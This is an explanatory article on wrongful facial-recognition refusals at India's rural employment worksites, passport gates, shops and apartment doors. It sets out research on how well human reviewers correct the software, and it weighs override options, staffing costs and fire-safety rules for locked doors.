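India's rural employment programme guarantees households a number of days of paid work each year. Supervisors record attendance with a phone app, which has matched workers' faces since March 2026. LibTech India (2025), a research group that studies public services, points out that workers renew their registration once but have to pass the attendance check every day. A worker whom the app recognises poorly can therefore fail repeatedly, like a tenant with a bad photo at the front door, but each failure can cost the worker a day's pay.

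Two of the group's researchers describe such failures in The Wire's *NMMS Didn't End Corruption in MGNREGA*. At one site in Karnataka, about 30 people waited five hours, and the app recorded only one of them in nearly 45 minutes of attempts. A man who had worked in the programme for over a decade lost three days' work because his face did not match. In one village, about 150 workers lost their attendance, and local officials asked for a lump sum to restore it. An official who controls an override without supervision can sell it to workers who need the wages.

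Some workers in Kangra, in the Himalayan foothills, went home rather than risk working a day without pay, according to Amar Ujala's *ऑनलाइन हाजिरी ने बांधे मजदूरों के हाथ* (2026). The district's project officer replied that the software had no widespread fault and that problems arose only where the mobile signal was weak. That may well explain many failures, but a worker loses the same day's pay whether the signal or the face match fails.

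The government has responded with offline recording and an exception for elderly and disabled workers and people with phone trouble. Since July 2026 the programme has provided nearly 460 million days of work, about 400 million of them recorded by face authentication, according to Daily Excelsior's *Chouhan launches upgraded NMMS app to curb fake attendance* (2026). The other 60 million or so, about 13 percent, must have been recorded another way. This is good evidence that a refusal need not cost a day's pay, but the total cannot include people who went home because nobody recorded them.

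### Facial differences and disabilities

The attendance app used to require workers to blink to prove that a live person was in front of the camera. This made it hard for visually impaired workers to register. Revised rules let them use an ordinary photograph if they have a disability certificate, according to The South India Times' *Employment Guarantee Scheme Workers Get Relief With NMMS App Rule Changes*. This is a simple and sensible fix, but workers without a certificate still have to get one.

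Blind people in the United States have similar trouble with selfie checks for government benefits. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people and analysed 219 Reddit posts. Someone who can't see the screen may need another person to line up the camera, and that person may then see private documents. The alternative is often a visit to an office, where some people had to say their Social Security number aloud. The visit can also take a day. Oommen and Sharma cite an estimate that in 35 states more than 10 percent of older people live over 45 miles from the nearest office.

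For people with scars, birthmarks, facial paralysis and other facial differences, the main evidence is a survey of 60 people, Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024). Among respondents who had tried electronic passport gates, 27 percent said the gates always worked for them, 23 percent said they worked only occasionally, and 12 percent said they never worked. People who had had trouble were probably more likely to answer. The survey also had no comparison group, and passport gates refuse people with typical faces too. Still, the share of ordinary travellers who can never get through is probably lower than 12 percent.

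The written answers are more informative than the percentages. One respondent dreads the gates because a border officer will probably ask what happened to their face, so they have friends or family go through behind them in case they need support. Another, whose face is changing, travels while their passport is fairly new. A third got a job offer but could not complete the required background check because identity apps did not accept their face as real. A count of refusals would not include the planning these people had to do around the next one.

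Having staff nearby does not always prevent embarrassment. In WIRED's *When Face Recognition Doesn’t Know Your Face Is a Face*, Autumn Gardiner, who has a genetic condition that affects the facial muscles, describes having a photo taken at a US driving licence office. The system kept rejecting the pictures, and more and more employees came over to help. Gardiner found it "humiliating and weird". It would have been kinder to have one employee there who had the power to accept the photo.

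Evidence on other groups is thinner. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested two commercial tools on 200 faces of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it. The tools did worse on the faces of people with Down syndrome, but they were guessing traits such as age and gender, so the results provide little evidence about whether a gate would recognise someone.

Rizwan watched an Anganwadi worker in Bihar ask a woman to take the scarf off her head so that the app might match her. Doing this in front of a queue harms a woman who covers her hair for religious reasons, even if the scan then succeeds and the system records a successful match.

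### The missing figures

To measure the harm a system does, its operator would have to count the people it still refuses after all their retries, time how long each waits to get in, and record how many give up. Operators rarely publish any of these figures.

The rural employment ministry's answer to parliament in July 2025, before face matching began, is typical. A member asked how many workers had been unable to record their attendance because of problems with the app. In its answer, *Discrepancies in NMMS App* (2025), the ministry gave no number, said that no loss of work or wages had come to its notice, and listed 95 complaints from the whole country. The programme had over 100 million active workers a year later. The small number of complaints could mean that problems were rare, or that workers did not know how to complain or did not expect it to help. When Rizwan asked Preeti whether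 she had complained, she said she did not know where to go.

Critics don't know how often wrongful refusals happen either. LibTech India's *Sharp Fall in Worker Rolls During the Transition from MGNREGA* (2026) found that the number of registered workers fell by 6.8 million in 15 days around the start of the new employment law. The group connects this to earlier falls during digital verification drives, but acknowledges that its data cannot show why any particular worker disappeared from the rolls. Its field researchers also documented people losing work over incomplete face checks, but could not say how common this was. The known cases do show that people have lost food and wages because of wrongful refusals.

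People who give up are the hardest to count. Shyamla Devi has lost nearly ten women from her centre since the scans began, and some of them got tired of failing in front of a camera. In the system's records, someone who gave up may look the same as someone who moved away or no longer needed the food. An operator could tell them apart by contacting a random sample of refused people a week later and asking whether they got what they came for.

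## How well people correct the system

An officer, gate agent or guard who steps in after a refusal often begins by comparing the person's face with a photo, as the software has just done. People do this easily with faces they know. With strangers' faces, they typically get only 70 to 80 percent of pairs right, where guessing would score 50, according to Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. Leading software does much better on good photos. Staff can still help most people whom the system has wrongly refused, but they do so far more reliably when they have information besides the face.

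### Passport officers

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, ran an experiment at the Sydney Passport Office. Students posing as applicants approached the officers' desks, where a laptop showed a photo for ten seconds, either of that student or of another who looked similar. The 30 officers rejected 6 percent of the valid photos and accepted 14 percent of the fraudulent ones. Real checks are often harder, because these photos were only days old and the look-alikes came from a small group.

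Two years later the researchers collected new photos from the students and asked officers to compare them with older ones. Officers and a control group of untrained students together correctly judged 70.9 percent of the same-person pairs and 89.4 percent of the different-person pairs. The officers took longer than the control group but were not significantly more accurate overall.

If the system refuses eight passengers per flight who are entitled to board, an agent with a 6 percent error rate would turn away about one of them every two flights. At 29 percent, the rate for the older photos, the agent would turn away more than two per flight. Airlines would surely notice that, so gate agents presumably don't decide by the face alone.

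The officers had done the job for more than eight years on average, but length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers learn little on the job because they seldom find out whether they were right. Some officers scored 100 percent and others below 70, so an employer could gain more by testing applicants for the job than by waiting for staff to improve with experience.

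Picking a face out of several is harder still. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, people reviewed lists of possible matches that commercial software had found for real passport photos. Untrained participants got more than half the lists wrong. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better.

### What untrained reviewers caught

The most detailed recent test of human review used errors that current software makes. In a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, Edakoth and colleagues ran photos of about 2,000 people through four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. They left out twins and looked for pairs of strangers whom each algorithm scored as highly alike. They grouped these pairs by the strictest threshold each one passed and took the three highest-scoring pairs at each of three levels.

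The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each saw 12 pairs from one algorithm on a tablet, nine of different people and three of the same person. The pairs came in random order, and there was no time limit. Reviewers rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" the people were different to "absolutely certain" they were the same. Nobody told them what the algorithm had decided.

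| Strictest threshold the pair passed | Different-person pairs that reviewers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers match | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Reviewers caught most of the software's false positives, including about four in five at the strictest setting. But they recognised only 67 percent of the same-person pairs. That figure counts "I am not sure" as "different", so some of the other 33 percent were doubts rather than firm rejections.

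The last two columns show separately how well reviewers can tell the pairs apart and which answer they lean towards. Signal detection theory, a standard model for such tasks, assumes every pair gives the reviewer some impression of likeness. These impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for same-person pairs and one for different-person pairs. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of zero is guessing. The criterion, c, is how much likeness the reviewer needs before answering "same", measured from the midpoint between the peaks. It works like the software's threshold, and a positive value means the reviewer leans towards "different".

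Both come from two percentages. If H is the share of same-person pairs that reviewers accept and F is the share of different-person pairs that they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. In the first row, z(0.67) is about 0.44 and z(0.085) is about −1.37, which gives a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.46. Reviewers with the same sensitivity but no leaning would have recognised 82 percent of the same-person pairs, and accepted 18 percent of the different-person pairs. Telling staff to be more generous would thus help entitled people at the price of admitting more impostors. Only higher sensitivity, from better photos or better reviewers, reduces both errors.

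Reviewers saw all the pairs mixed together and probably applied one standard throughout. The criterion c would then be lower in the last row because the strangers there looked more alike, which moved the midpoint from which c is measured. The distance from the reviewers' standard to the same-person peak is about 0.44 in every row, which fits this explanation. It is also simpler than the one given by Edakoth and colleagues, who read the lower criterion as a weaker leaning towards "different".

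Strict thresholds keep out more impostors, even though the researchers warn that they make human review less effective. Reviewers miss a larger share of the false positives at strict settings because those errors are harder to spot, but there are far fewer of them. In a million comparisons between strangers, the software makes 1,000 false positives at the 1 in 1,000 threshold, and about 90 get through if reviewers miss them at the rates in the table. At 1 in 100,000, it makes ten, and about two get through.

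Reviewers' error rates also varied with the algorithm. At the strictest setting, they accepted about 17 percent of the false positives from two of the algorithms and about 29 percent from the worst. But each algorithm supplied only three pairs at that setting, so one unusually similar pair could account for much of the gap.

### What this means for people the system has refused

The 67 percent figure does not show that human reviewers would fail to recognise one in three wrongfully refused travellers. Edakoth and colleagues chose same-person pairs that the software had matched, at scores above every threshold in the table. A wrongfully refused traveller usually has a pair of photos that the software failed to match, or no usable pair at all. Reviewers might do worse in these cases, since glare and ageing make faces harder for humans to recognise too, or they might do better, because a person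 can see that a scarf or a shadow is the problem. The study used only clean, well-lit portraits, so it cannot show which is more likely.

The mix of pairs also differed from that at a real gate. Reviewers saw three different-person pairs for every same-person pair, which may have led them to answer "different" more often. At a gate, most refused people are probably entitled to pass, and staff who learn this will tend to answer "same", which helps impostors as well as entitled travellers. Mueller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people missed about 25 percent of different-person pairs when these made up half the test, but nearly 50 percent when they made up a tenth.

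Suppose that 99 of 100 refused people are entitled and one is an impostor. A reviewer who recognised 67 percent of the entitled people by face would turn away 33 of them, along with the impostor in most cases. About 97 percent of the people turned away would be entitled. A reviewer as good as the Sydney officers were with live applicants would turn away only six of the 99, but roughly seven in eight people turned away would still be entitled. When impostors are this rare, a reviewer's opinion that the faces differ is not enough reason to keep somebody out.

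Staff at a gate or door can usually get better evidence than the two pictures the software compared. A gate agent can look for the passenger's name on the booking and ask where they are connecting. A guard can ring the tenant's flat or call a neighbour. These checks don't depend on the camera angle or the age of the photo, so they can work for people whom the face check fails. Looking again at the same two pictures is a less independent check. In the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, people's ratings of same-person pairs correlated at about 0.5 with the software's scores, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one, so people and software tend to struggle with some of the same faces.

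A passport check falls in between. It adds a document that few impostors can forge, and often a better photo. But if an impostor has borrowed a real passport from someone who looks similar, staff can catch them only by comparing faces or asking questions.

A neighbour or long-serving doorman knows the tenant, and White and colleagues note that people are extremely accurate with familiar faces. An apartment building can therefore have better reviewers than an airport without training anybody, provided that the person answering the intercom can see a picture of who is outside and has met the residents. Staff at a call centre in another city lack this advantage because they don't know the residents.

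### Knowing what the software decided

Staff who deal with refusals also know that the software has rejected the person. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how much such knowledge changes a person's judgement. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult face pairs on paper and analysed the answers of 343. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or another human. Each pair carried the "same" label for half of these volunteers and the "different" label for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

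| What volunteers were told | Same-person pairs recognised | Different-person pairs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels changed how readily people judged two faces to be the same person (their criterion). They barely changed people's ability to tell matching faces from non-matching ones (their sensitivity), so the labels had not distracted people from the faces. Labels from a computer and from a human had the same effect, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people than said they distrusted computers.

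The last row applies to a wrongly refused person. Reviewers recognised 66 percent of same-person pairs when they had been told "different", six points fewer than when they had been told "same". The bias is real but modest. It could be stronger at work, where staff have seen the software be right thousands of times. It could also reverse. Howard and colleagues suggest that in travel, where most failed matches have an innocent explanation, staff may get into the habit of overruling them.

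A vendor's accuracy claims can add to the bias. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) told 94 people that the software advising them was 95 percent accurate, 70 percent accurate or of unknown accuracy. Its actual accuracy was always about 93 percent. People who were told 70 percent made less use of correct advice but coped relatively better when the advice was wrong. Staff at a fallback desk deal mostly with the software's failures, so the share of past refusals that were wrongful would be more useful to them than the software's overall accuracy.

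People might also correct the software better if it gave them more detailed advice, such as a similarity score. Mueller and colleagues showed people in London 160 face pairs, of which 10 percent were of different people. One group saw the software's verdict and another its similarity score. The two groups were equally good at telling the pairs apart, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match". Those who saw the score trusted the software less when the score was near the threshold. When the system refuses a passenger, US airlines receive only "no match". A score might help their gate agents distinguish a near miss from a hopeless photo. Other experiments, however, have found little or no gain in accuracy from showing scores.

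The order of events may matter more. In Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, 86 people judged face pairs with the help of software that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one condition they decided first, and saw the software's verdict only if it contradicted them. Their final answers were 93.17 percent correct, slightly better than the software alone, but the improvement over seeing the verdict from the start was not statistically significant. This method also gave no warning when a person independently made the same mistake as the software, which happened in 1.92 percent of decisions. In another 0.9 percent, people gave in to wrong advice. Person and software were therefore both wrong in 2.82 percent of decisions, compared with 2.12 percent when the verdict was shown immediately.

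A gate agent can't easily judge a passenger's face before learning the software's decision, since the shut gate has already revealed it. Remote reviewers could, if an operator sent them a mixture of accepted and refused faces without the verdicts, but they would spend much of their time on people who did not need their help.

### Hurried decisions

Queues leave staff little time to compare faces. In Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They judged whether each pair showed the same person, then saw the answer from simulated software and judged again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the software was right 92.3 percent of the time.

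People were right 65.3 percent of the time on their own and 78.9 percent with the software's help. When they had only two seconds, they were least accurate and relied on the software most. With the software's help, they were right 77.6 percent of the time at two seconds and 79.8 percent at ten, so an operator who slows the queue but changes nothing else should expect a small improvement.

When the software was wrong, its advice misled people at every speed. They switched to its wrong answer 33 percent of the time when they had called their first answer a guess, and 6.7 percent of the time when they had called it definite. These percentages include first answers that were already wrong, so people who started out right switched more often than that. A gate agent is therefore most likely to side with a wrongful refusal when unsure. The experiment was harsher than a gate in one respect, because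 the faces disappeared before the advice arrived and people could not look again. It included only two software errors at each speed.

Tiredness also affects how well people compare faces. Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people became more likely to mistake two different people for the same person as a long session went on. Rotating staff between the refusals desk and other work would be an easy precaution.

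In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the software alone did better than the people it was advising, and they note that earlier studies found the same. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, none of the participants scored 100 percent even with perfect software, although they knew that it had been more than 99.9 percent accurate on similar tests. If staff reviewed every traveller, they would overturn many correct decisions to fix a few wrong ones, so it would be better for them not to interfere. Reviewing only refusals can still help, because the software's accuracy is zero among entitled people it has already refused, and a reviewer who recognised even half of them would be an improvement. The operator has to weigh this against the number of impostors the same reviewer would admit.

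### Averaging human and machine judgements

People and software can do better together if they judge separately and somebody combines their answers. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, used ratings that 73 people, from students to professional face examiners, had given to 84 pairs of faces. They put an algorithm's similarity scores on the same scale as the human ratings and averaged the two.

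Averaging the system's score with a human reviewer's helps when the two make different mistakes. Suppose a gate needs a score of 50 out of 100, and glare lowers the right traveller's score to 44. A reviewer who can see past the glare gives 70, so the average is 57 and the gate opens. An impostor who also scored 44 might get 20 from the reviewer, so the average would be 32 and the gate would stay closed.

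Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a same-person pair gets a higher likeness score than a different-person pair, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The algorithm alone scored 0.947. When the researchers averaged its ratings with those of each of the 73 people in turn, mean accuracy was 0.962, but about a quarter of these combinations did worse than the algorithm alone, and the worst scored 0.874, because the least accurate people lowered the result. When they averaged only with people whose own accuracy was within 0.092 of the algorithm's, and otherwise used the algorithm alone, the mean rose to 0.969 and no result was below 0.947.

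A person can be clearly worse than the software and still improve its decisions. Someone who scores 0.86 alone improves the results of an algorithm that scores 0.947, but someone who scores 0.75 generally does not. In a second test with 184 people, averaging the algorithm's judgments with everybody's gave a mean score of 0.944, below the 0.958 of the algorithm alone. Averaging only with selected partners raised the mean to 0.975.

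These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same data they used to measure the benefit. The algorithm in the main test also dates from 2015. Today's software is more accurate, so fewer people would be accurate enough to help it with ordinary photos, though refused travellers' photos often aren't ordinary.

An operator using the method would have to test its reviewers, collect their ratings before they saw the software's score, and use the combined score to decide whether to open the gate. This is feasible for a remote team but awkward at a boarding gate. The method also uses only the two pictures, so it would not help a traveller with no stored photo.

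### Shops that check before they exclude

The cases below, from shops that use watchlists, show what happens outside the laboratory when busy employees are supposed to check the software's results before acting on them. These shops' main problem is false positives, so the cases are poor evidence of how often staff let through people whom a gate has wrongly refused.

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, tried facial recognition in 25 stores from February to September 2024. The cameras scanned faces almost 226 million times, including repeat scans of the same people, and produced 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025). Two trained staff members had to verify each alert, RNZ (2025) reports. Staff approached the wrong person nine times and asked the shopper to leave in two of those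 cases, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The check seems to have helped a lot. About 31 percent of alerts went unconfirmed, and if most of those were false, the check spared several hundred shoppers a confrontation. If all nine mistakes came from confirmed alerts, about one in 134 confirmations was wrong. But *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, points out that the stores kept poor records, so the true number of failures is uncertain.

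Two colleagues looking at the same blurred picture are likely to make the same mistake, especially if one has already said "that's him", so a second reviewer helps less than if their mistakes were independent. If each independently missed 21 percent of false positives, as the untrained reviewers did at the strictest setting, both would miss only about 4 percent. The inquiry found that Foodstuffs had not checked its watchlist for low-quality images before the trial, and that this contributed to one serious misidentification.

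The Privacy Commissioner concluded that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act, but insisted on human checks because the software, trained overseas, might be less accurate for Māori and Pacific people. People are also often worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they know less well, so it matters who does the checking.

Human review hardly existed at Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. Employees followed shoppers, accused them in front of their families, searched them and called the police, according to Fortune (2023). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that the system had produced thousands of false positives. In December 2023 Rite Aid settled, accepting a ban on its use of facial recognition without admitting or denying the charges.

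The FTC complaint describes how the human check failed at Rite Aid. The company used low-quality pictures, did not track false positives, and trained staff mainly to work the website. A later version of the system let employees report a "bad match", and company policy required them to. But Rite Aid did not make sure that they did, so it had no reliable way to learn from staff in the store who could see that an alert was wrong.

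Catching some of these errors required no skill with faces. The software sometimes matched customers with people Rite Aid had listed for incidents thousands of miles away, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. An employee who saw the place and date of the original incident would have had good reason to doubt the match.

At Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, staff apparently acted against the wrong person after a correct alert. In early 2026 three employees approached Warren Rajah in a London store and made him leave without his shopping (Donaldson, 2026, *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store*). Another person in the shop had triggered the alert. Facewatch, which supplies the system, later told Rajah he was not in its database, and Sainsbury's blamed human error.

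It happened again on 6 August, when two managers told Matt Arnold, who was buying drinks for a comedy night, that they could not serve him because of an earlier incident. Sainsbury's and Facewatch again said the software had been right and the staff wrong. On his way out, Arnold saw his face on a monitor with a red ring around it, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*. The ring could mean the system had flagged him, or only that the monitor rings any face it detects.

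Facewatch advertises 99.98 percent accuracy. This figure covers two algorithms and a human check, but not what shop staff do after they receive an alert. Facewatch sent British retailers 297,433 alerts in the first half of 2026. If two in every 10,000 were wrong, about 60 were false. Nobody has published a count of correct alerts that led staff to the wrong shopper, which happened in both known Sainsbury's cases.

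Timing may be part of the trouble. A trained manager is supposed to review every match, but alerts can stay on staff devices for up to an hour, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure*. By then the person who triggered the alert may have left, and a manager searching the aisles has to compare a small picture with many strangers. Clothes would probably be a better guide than faces, since the picture is from the same visit. A manager could also ask the shopper's name or check the camera footage before acting on the match. Sainsbury's switched the system off at Arnold's store while it retrained the staff, and kept to its plan to install it in about 150 more stores before Christmas.

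## Ways to override a refusal on the spot

A person wrongly refused at a locked gate or door stays outside, so the owner needs to have planned another way in. A second try or a spare key needs no staff, while other methods rely on somebody who can override the system. All these methods differ in how fast they work, who can't use them and how much security the owner gives up.

### Trying again

In a guided retry, the screen shows what went wrong and prompts the person to try again. This takes about five seconds and costs almost nothing. "Please take off your hat" is more useful than "access denied", and a spoken version helps people who can't see the screen. Advice on improving the picture gives an impostor little help. Showing the similarity score would be riskier, because an impostor could adjust make-up or lighting until the score rose.

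Retries don't help someone whose photo is missing, and they also give impostors more chances to get in. In the earlier example of a door with 400 people enrolled, three independent tries would raise a stranger's chance of matching somebody from about 4 percent to nearly 12 percent. The real increase would be smaller, because the same face tends to get similar scores each time.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), though written for online services, offer a benchmark. They allow at most five failed face logins in a row, or ten if the system also has good enough presentation attack detection. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. At a gate, two or three tries are probably enough, since most people who only needed a better pose will have got through by then.

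### Adding a second photo

In the boarding study, the best algorithm missed far fewer travellers when it had several stored photos of each one. At a building, staff can take a second photo right after an override, in the light that caused the trouble, which takes perhaps a minute. In the earlier example, the five poorly recognised tenants each failed 117 scans a year. If a new photo made the system recognise them as well as their neighbours, each would fail one or two a year.

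Each extra photo gives strangers one more image to match. With two photos for each of 400 residents, a stranger's chance of matching somebody could rise from 4 to nearly 8 percent. Storing an impostor's photo under a tenant's name would be a worse mistake, because the door would then open for the impostor every time. Staff should therefore confirm the person's identity by some means other than the face before they add a photo.

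### Keys, cards and codes

A key opens the door in seconds without staff, and a mechanical key works without electricity. But a key doesn't help people who have lost theirs or never had one, such as a visiting carer, and anyone who borrows or steals one can get in.

A code can't be lost like a physical key, but people forget codes and share them. Short codes are easy to guess at a door that accepts any resident's code. If 400 residents each have their own four-digit code, a random guess opens the door 4 percent of the time, which is no better than the face scan. With six digits, the chance falls to one in 2,500. Blocking the keypad after several wrong guesses would also help, but a prankster could then lock out the whole building.

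An owner who installed face entry for security can require two forms of identification. NIST permits face login only together with a physical item, such as a card or phone, and requires agencies always to offer a non-biometric alternative. At an apartment door, tenants could normally use a fob and their face, or the fob and a personal code if the scan failed. Someone who stole the fob would still need the code. Everyone would have to carry a fob, though, which removes most of the scanner's convenience.

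### Asking a person for help

A document check, which might take 45 seconds, suits airports because nearly every international traveller has a passport to hand. It works less well in residential buildings, since a tenant coming back from a run may have no document, and a driving licence may show an old address. A guard there therefore also needs an up-to-date list of tenants. Staff may also miss an impostor with a borrowed document.

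One remote attendant can cover many doors if they can see and hear the person, look up the records and release the lock. If the attendant answers promptly, the exchange might take two minutes.

The closest published standard for this job is NIST's rules for "trusted referees", staff who help people who can't prove their identity in the usual way. NIST requires identity services to train referees to compare faces, including those of relatives and twins, and to retest them every year. Referees can work remotely by video, but they must have good video and high-definition monitors.

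NIST does not accept personal questions as proof of identity, presumably because other people can find out the answers. Opening the door to anyone who knows a tenant's name and birthday is therefore a weak check. It is better for the attendant to send a code to the phone number on file, which NIST allows to stay valid for ten minutes. However, a tenant whose phone is dead cannot receive the code, and a deaf tenant cannot use an audio-only intercom.

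Another person can also vouch for whoever was refused. NIST recommends that identity services allow this, and requires them to allow it for people under 18. The person vouching must have proved their own identity to at least the same standard. At an apartment entrance, a neighbour who has just passed the scan could vouch for the child behind them while the attendant notes both names. The child gets in, and the building records an override instead of a tailgating alert.

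Staff on site can do all these things, and can walk to the door if the equipment is broken. They are usually the quickest option but cost the most, and they can't help if they are on a break or dealing with somebody else.

### An ordinary door beside the scanner

If face entry is optional, people who expect the camera to fail can use a staffed desk or an ordinary lock from the start, which spares them a public refusal. At a desk, they have to wait in the ordinary queue, so this option is little help if the operator closes most of the desks.

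Lord Sharpe of Epsom, then a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that at most UK ports about 90 percent of eligible passengers use the gates successfully, according to Parallel Parliament's *Passport e-Gates Network Outage Debate* (2024). The other 10 percent presumably includes people the gates refused and people who preferred a desk. If an operator staffed the desks only for the failures expected from laboratory tests, it would have far too few officers. Impostors can also choose a desk, so the checks there have to be good enough on their own.

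### What an override needs in practice

A refused person has to be able to find help. The refusal screen can show where the nearest staff member is, or point to a call button that a child or wheelchair user can reach.

Whoever comes to help must also have the authority to open the gate. Lord Sharpe said that roving officers near the UK gates "do not control who can pass through the eGates". He was reassuring peers that the border stays secure when no such officer is present, but his remark also suggests that a refused traveller who finds a roving officer may still have to go to the desk.

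The person deciding whether to override a refusal needs evidence beyond the face, such as the booking or the tenant list, and it should be on their screen when the call arrives.

A time limit stops a slow decision from becoming a refusal. At a boarding gate, an agent who is unsure after two minutes could call a supervisor while the aircraft door is still open. At an apartment building with two sets of doors, the attendant could let the person wait in the lobby while the check continues.

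Finally, staff need to log their decisions. For each session with a trusted referee, NIST requires a record of why the person needed one, who the referee was, what evidence the referee saw and what the referee decided, including the reasons for any refusal. A landlord could use such a log to find tenants who need a better photo, and to notice guards who never override the system or do so suspiciously often.

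The override must also update any other records that depend on the scan. When an airline employee boards a foreign visitor manually, only the passenger list shows the departure. Grother and colleagues note that the border agency may later investigate whether that visitor overstayed. The visitor could therefore have trouble on the next trip.

Outsiders can check how well overrides work only if the operator publishes figures. The Home Office was asked in Parliament to publish its investigation into a failure of the UK gates. It replied that, for law enforcement reasons, it does not comment on the performance of border systems (Parallel Parliament, *Immigration Controls*, 2024). Some details could help smugglers, but figures on how long refused travellers wait seem unlikely to.

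### Staffing a boarding gate

For a flight of 420 passengers, suppose each manual check takes 45 seconds, though a real check could be quicker or slower.

| Share of passengers refused | Passengers needing a check | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% (best algorithm in the boarding study) | 0.5 | 25 seconds |
| 1.3% (NEC-3, from 2018) | 5.5 | 4 minutes |
| 2% (the most that the US government's match rate implies) | 8.4 | 6 minutes |
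| 5% (the limit NIST recommends for online login) | 21 | 16 minutes |

Even at a 5 percent refusal rate, one agent can cope if boarding takes half an hour, because checks would take up 52.5 percent of that time. If refused passengers turn up at random, a standard queueing formula gives their average wait for the agent as *bs* / [2(1 − *b*)], where *b* is the share of time the agent is busy and *s* is the length of a check. The average wait is about 25 seconds at a 5 percent refusal rate and 4 seconds at 1.3 percent. It would be longer if the agent also had to tag bags and answer questions.

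The calculation no longer holds when refusals come all at once. If glare spoils every picture for ten minutes, about 140 passengers will need a check, which is 105 minutes of work. The agent would do better to switch off the camera and board everyone with passes and passports. The agent could do this after five refusals in a row. Even at a 5 percent refusal rate, any five passengers in a row would all be refused by chance only about once in three million, so such a run almost certainly means something is wrong with the equipment.

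### A front door at 3 a.m.

Apartment buildings have few refusals at night, but having someone ready to deal with them is expensive. In the earlier example of a building with 100 tenants, someone fails two tries in a row about 95 times a year. If 3 percent of entries happen between midnight and 6 a.m., about three of those failures happen then.

A guard who covers those six hours every night works 2,190 hours a year. At an assumed $25 an hour, that costs about $55,000, or $18,000 for each tenant helped. One remote attendant covering 200 such buildings would get about 570 calls a year, fewer than two a night. At the same wage, the attendant would cost about $96 per call, or $274 per building each year. Spare keys at $10 each would cost the landlord a one-time total of $1,000.

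If a building already has a night guard, having the guard override refusals costs almost nothing extra. A landlord without a guard has little excuse for not providing keys, and can use a remote attendant for people who don't have a key. An attendant who gets so few calls will probably have other work or may be asleep, so the landlord should place a test call now and then.

### When the power or the server fails

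When the power goes off, a "fail safe" lock can be opened from the outside and a "fail secure" lock stays locked, according to iDigHardware (2023), a website about door hardware. People inside can normally still leave in both cases. Magnetic locks are always fail safe, because the magnet needs electricity to hold the door.

During a power cut in an apartment building, a fail-safe front door lets in anyone who pushes it, while a fail-secure one keeps out every tenant who lacks a mechanical key. *UFC 4-021-02NF*, a US military design manual, says that a fail-secure door needs a key to open it from the public side when the power is off. An electronic fob would not work unless the reader and the lock had battery power.

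"Fail safe" refers only to a loss of power. If the face-matching server crashes but the electricity stays on, the magnet keeps holding the door shut. Cutting the power will not reveal this, so an owner should also test the lock with the server disconnected.

### Getting out in a fire

Fire rules generally prevent an owner from requiring a face scan to leave. In England and Wales, *The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005* requires that anyone who may need an emergency door be able to open it easily and immediately. In the US, OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* requires that employees be able to open exit doors from the inside at all times without keys, tools or special knowledge.

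London Fire Brigade's *Security Doors and Other Security Measures for Premises* (2022) accepts centrally controlled electric locks on fire exits only if they unlock when the power fails or the fire alarm sounds, and have a manual switch nearby. In homes, the brigade can recommend its standards but not enforce them.

The International Code Council's *Doors in the means of egress* describes US model rules for a door with a sensor that releases the electric lock as someone approaches from inside. If that fails, a button beside the door cuts the lock's power directly. A separate mechanical latch can keep the door locked from the outside while the electric lock is released. The rules allow some delayed or staff-controlled exits, for example in dementia units, but those doors must unlock at once if the sprinklers or fire detectors go off.

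These rules protect people already inside. If the scanner refuses a parent whose child is upstairs, the parent still needs a key or someone to open the door.

### Britain's gate failures in 2024

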